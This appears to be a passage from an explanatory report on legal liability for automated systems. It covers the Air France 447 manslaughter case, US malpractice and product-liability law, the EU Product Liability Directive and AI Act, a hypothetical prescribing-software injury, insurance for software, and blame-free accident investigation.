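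### Flight 447: acquittal and conviction

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter over the deaths of the 228 people on Flight 447. They accused Air France of failing to train its pilots for iced-up airspeed probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about the probes, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

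A Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found that they had made mistakes, but that these had not been proven to cause the crash. Causation is hard to prove in such a case because nobody can know whether better training would have enabled this crew to save the aircraft. Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal, although they had earlier asked the court to drop the charges.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026). The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reported that presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. On this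 reasoning, the crew's mistakes resulted from the companies' failures and did not excuse the companies.

This reasoning is partly persuasive, because a company that knows its probes can freeze should expect some crews to respond badly, especially if it has not trained them. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Other crews had kept control after similar failures, and French accident investigators had given much more weight to the pilots' actions. The judgment is reasonable as a decision about whom to hold responsible for the crash, but it does not cover all the causes.

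Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died, and Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* equates each fine to a few minutes of company revenue. Families cared more about the finding of guilt. Daniele Lamy, who heads a victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said the verdict had restored the dead pilots' reputations. For Nelson Faria Marinho, who also lost a son, only prison sentences for executives would have been enough.

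Both companies announced appeals to France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, so the convictions are not final. That court reviews points of law, but a lawyer for the families said it could order another full trial. The case shows that blame can move from human operators to the organisations behind them, as Elish would want, although it took 17 years.

### Malpractice, defective products and federal approval

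Most injured people want compensation, which does not require a criminal conviction. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and injured them as a result. Following a computer's advice is not a complete defence, because a competent colleague might have questioned it.

Patients bring product liability claims against the manufacturer, usually arguing that a particular unit was badly made, that the whole design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product or a service. They treated Jeppesen's printed charts as products in the 1980s, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app. Manufacturers of prescription drugs and devices can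 usually satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor, a rule that makes little sense when no doctor is involved.

Federal approval of a medical device can block patients' claims against its manufacturer. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The FDA had approved this type of catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a patient cannot sue under state law if the claim would impose safety requirements different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

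The majority reasoned that a jury sees only the injured patient, whereas the FDA also considers the patients a device helps. The dissenting judge, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought Congress had never meant to take away injured patients' right to sue. FDA approval can also rest on limited evidence, because trials of a few hundred people cannot detect rare harm.

The ruling protects the makers of implanted defibrillators and would have protected the maker of SEDASYS, the sedation machine. It would probably not have protected AECL, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance based on similarity to an older device does not generally block lawsuits. It is less clear whether the ruling protects the maker of Control-IQ, the insulin program that the FDA placed in a middle category. Aircraft manufacturers have no such protection, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that FAA approval of a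 design does not by itself prevent product liability claims.

### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI and programs used over the internet. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

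A patient could find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers remain responsible for updates they control, but they can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for the unpredictable behaviour Matthias described.

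The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In July 2026 an amending law postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Most of the duties do not apply directly to aircraft. The EU has to build them into its aviation rules instead, which EASA's AI proposals are partly meant to do.

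The delay also affects lawsuits. Under the new directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. For about 20 months, patients will be able to sue under the directive, but in most cases they will not be able to cite a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties. They can still cite breaches of the existing medical device rules.

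### A renewal that misses an interaction

Suppose a man in Utah takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Another doctor prescribes itraconazole for a fungal infection without checking what else he takes. The labels forbid combining the two because itraconazole raises simvastatin levels in the blood, which can cause severe muscle damage and kidney failure. Two weeks later, his simvastatin runs out. Prescribing software finds the itraconazole in his pharmacy records but misses the conflict and renews the simvastatin for 90 days. A pharmacy fills the prescription, and he develops kidney failure.

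He could sue several parties:

| Defendant | What he would have to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, for negligence | A careful company would have caught the interaction | It followed the safeguards agreed with the state |
| Software company, for a defective product | The design was unreasonably dangerous, or its warnings were inadequate | The software provides a service and is not a product |
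| Doctor named on the renewal | The doctor owed him a duty and did not meet the professional standard | The doctor never treated him |
| Doctor who prescribed itraconazole | A competent doctor would have checked his other medicines | He did not mention simvastatin |
| Pharmacy | A competent pharmacist would have noticed the conflict | The prescription was valid |

*Riegel* would not protect the software company if the FDA had never approved the program. Utah's agreement with the company might excuse the named doctor from certain professional rules, but that would not automatically cancel a patient's right to sue. The man would also have to prove that the renewal caused his injury. The renewal made no difference if he still had a month's supply of old tablets when his muscles began to break down.

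The claim against the software company would be weaker if the patient had bought the itraconazole abroad, so that it was missing from his records. He would then have to show that the software should have asked about the drug more clearly. If the software did ask and he forgot to answer, a jury might put much of the fault on him.

Suppose instead that the software had the record, and a jury sets the patient's losses at $1 million. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the software company, 25% to the doctor who prescribed itraconazole, 15% to the pharmacy and 10% to the patient for not mentioning the drug. In Utah each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the software company owes $500,000. If the company is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient collects only $400,000, from the doctor and the pharmacy.

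No EU country appears to let software prescribe on its own. If one did, the same patient could sue the manufacturer under the new directive without proving negligence. If the manufacturer were based outside the EU, he could sue its importer or representative in the EU. The other doctor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient, though the patient's own mistake might. With the same losses and shares of fault, the manufacturer could therefore owe him €900,000 and would have to recover what it could from the doctor and the pharmacy. Claims against those two would depend on national law, which usually requires the patient to prove fault.

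### What malpractice insurance changes

Doctronic announced in January 2026 that it had bought malpractice insurance covering its software. In the Utah example, such a policy could pay the company's lawyers and the $500,000, even if the company had no money. It would not make the software a licensed practitioner, and the patient would still have to prove his case. Such insurance has also become more important since January 2026, when American insurers gained standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies.

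The main weakness is that software repeats its mistakes. A doctor who overlooks a drug interaction may catch it in the next patient, but a program that lacks the rule for that interaction can fail to flag it for everyone who takes both drugs. A common policy for an American doctor pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If the same fault injured 20 people and the company owed each of them $500,000, the total would be $10 million, more than three times that annual limit. Doctronic does not appear to have published its policy's limits.

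Insurers could also make the software safer by demanding tests or charging higher premiums for software that prescribes risky drugs. But they need to know how often claims occur to set sensible premiums, and prescribing software is too new to have produced much data.

### Investigating without assigning blame

Lawsuits give everyone involved a reason to say as little as possible. Aviation therefore separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Investigators can examine the crew, the designers and the regulator together without having to decide who should pay.

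Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes that cause no accident. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person who committed them reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The reports can reveal a confusing display before it contributes to a fatal accident, but they cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

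Medicine has adopted parts of aviation's approach to safety investigations. A 2005 American law protects some safety reports from use in lawsuits. Since 2023, England has had an independent health investigation body that does not assign blame and keeps most witness evidence confidential. But medical investigators often have less evidence than aviation investigators. Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders, while a hospital may not know which version of a program made a decision or what data it used. Prescribing software could keep such a record more easily than a doctor can.

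Investigating without blame does not satisfy people who want someone held responsible for a death, and it does not prevent prosecutions. France runs criminal and safety investigations at the same time, which can discourage witnesses from speaking freely to either. The criminal process is also much slower. French safety investigators published their final report on Flight 447 in 2012, and airlines replaced the probes and improved pilot training long before the appeal court convicted anyone.
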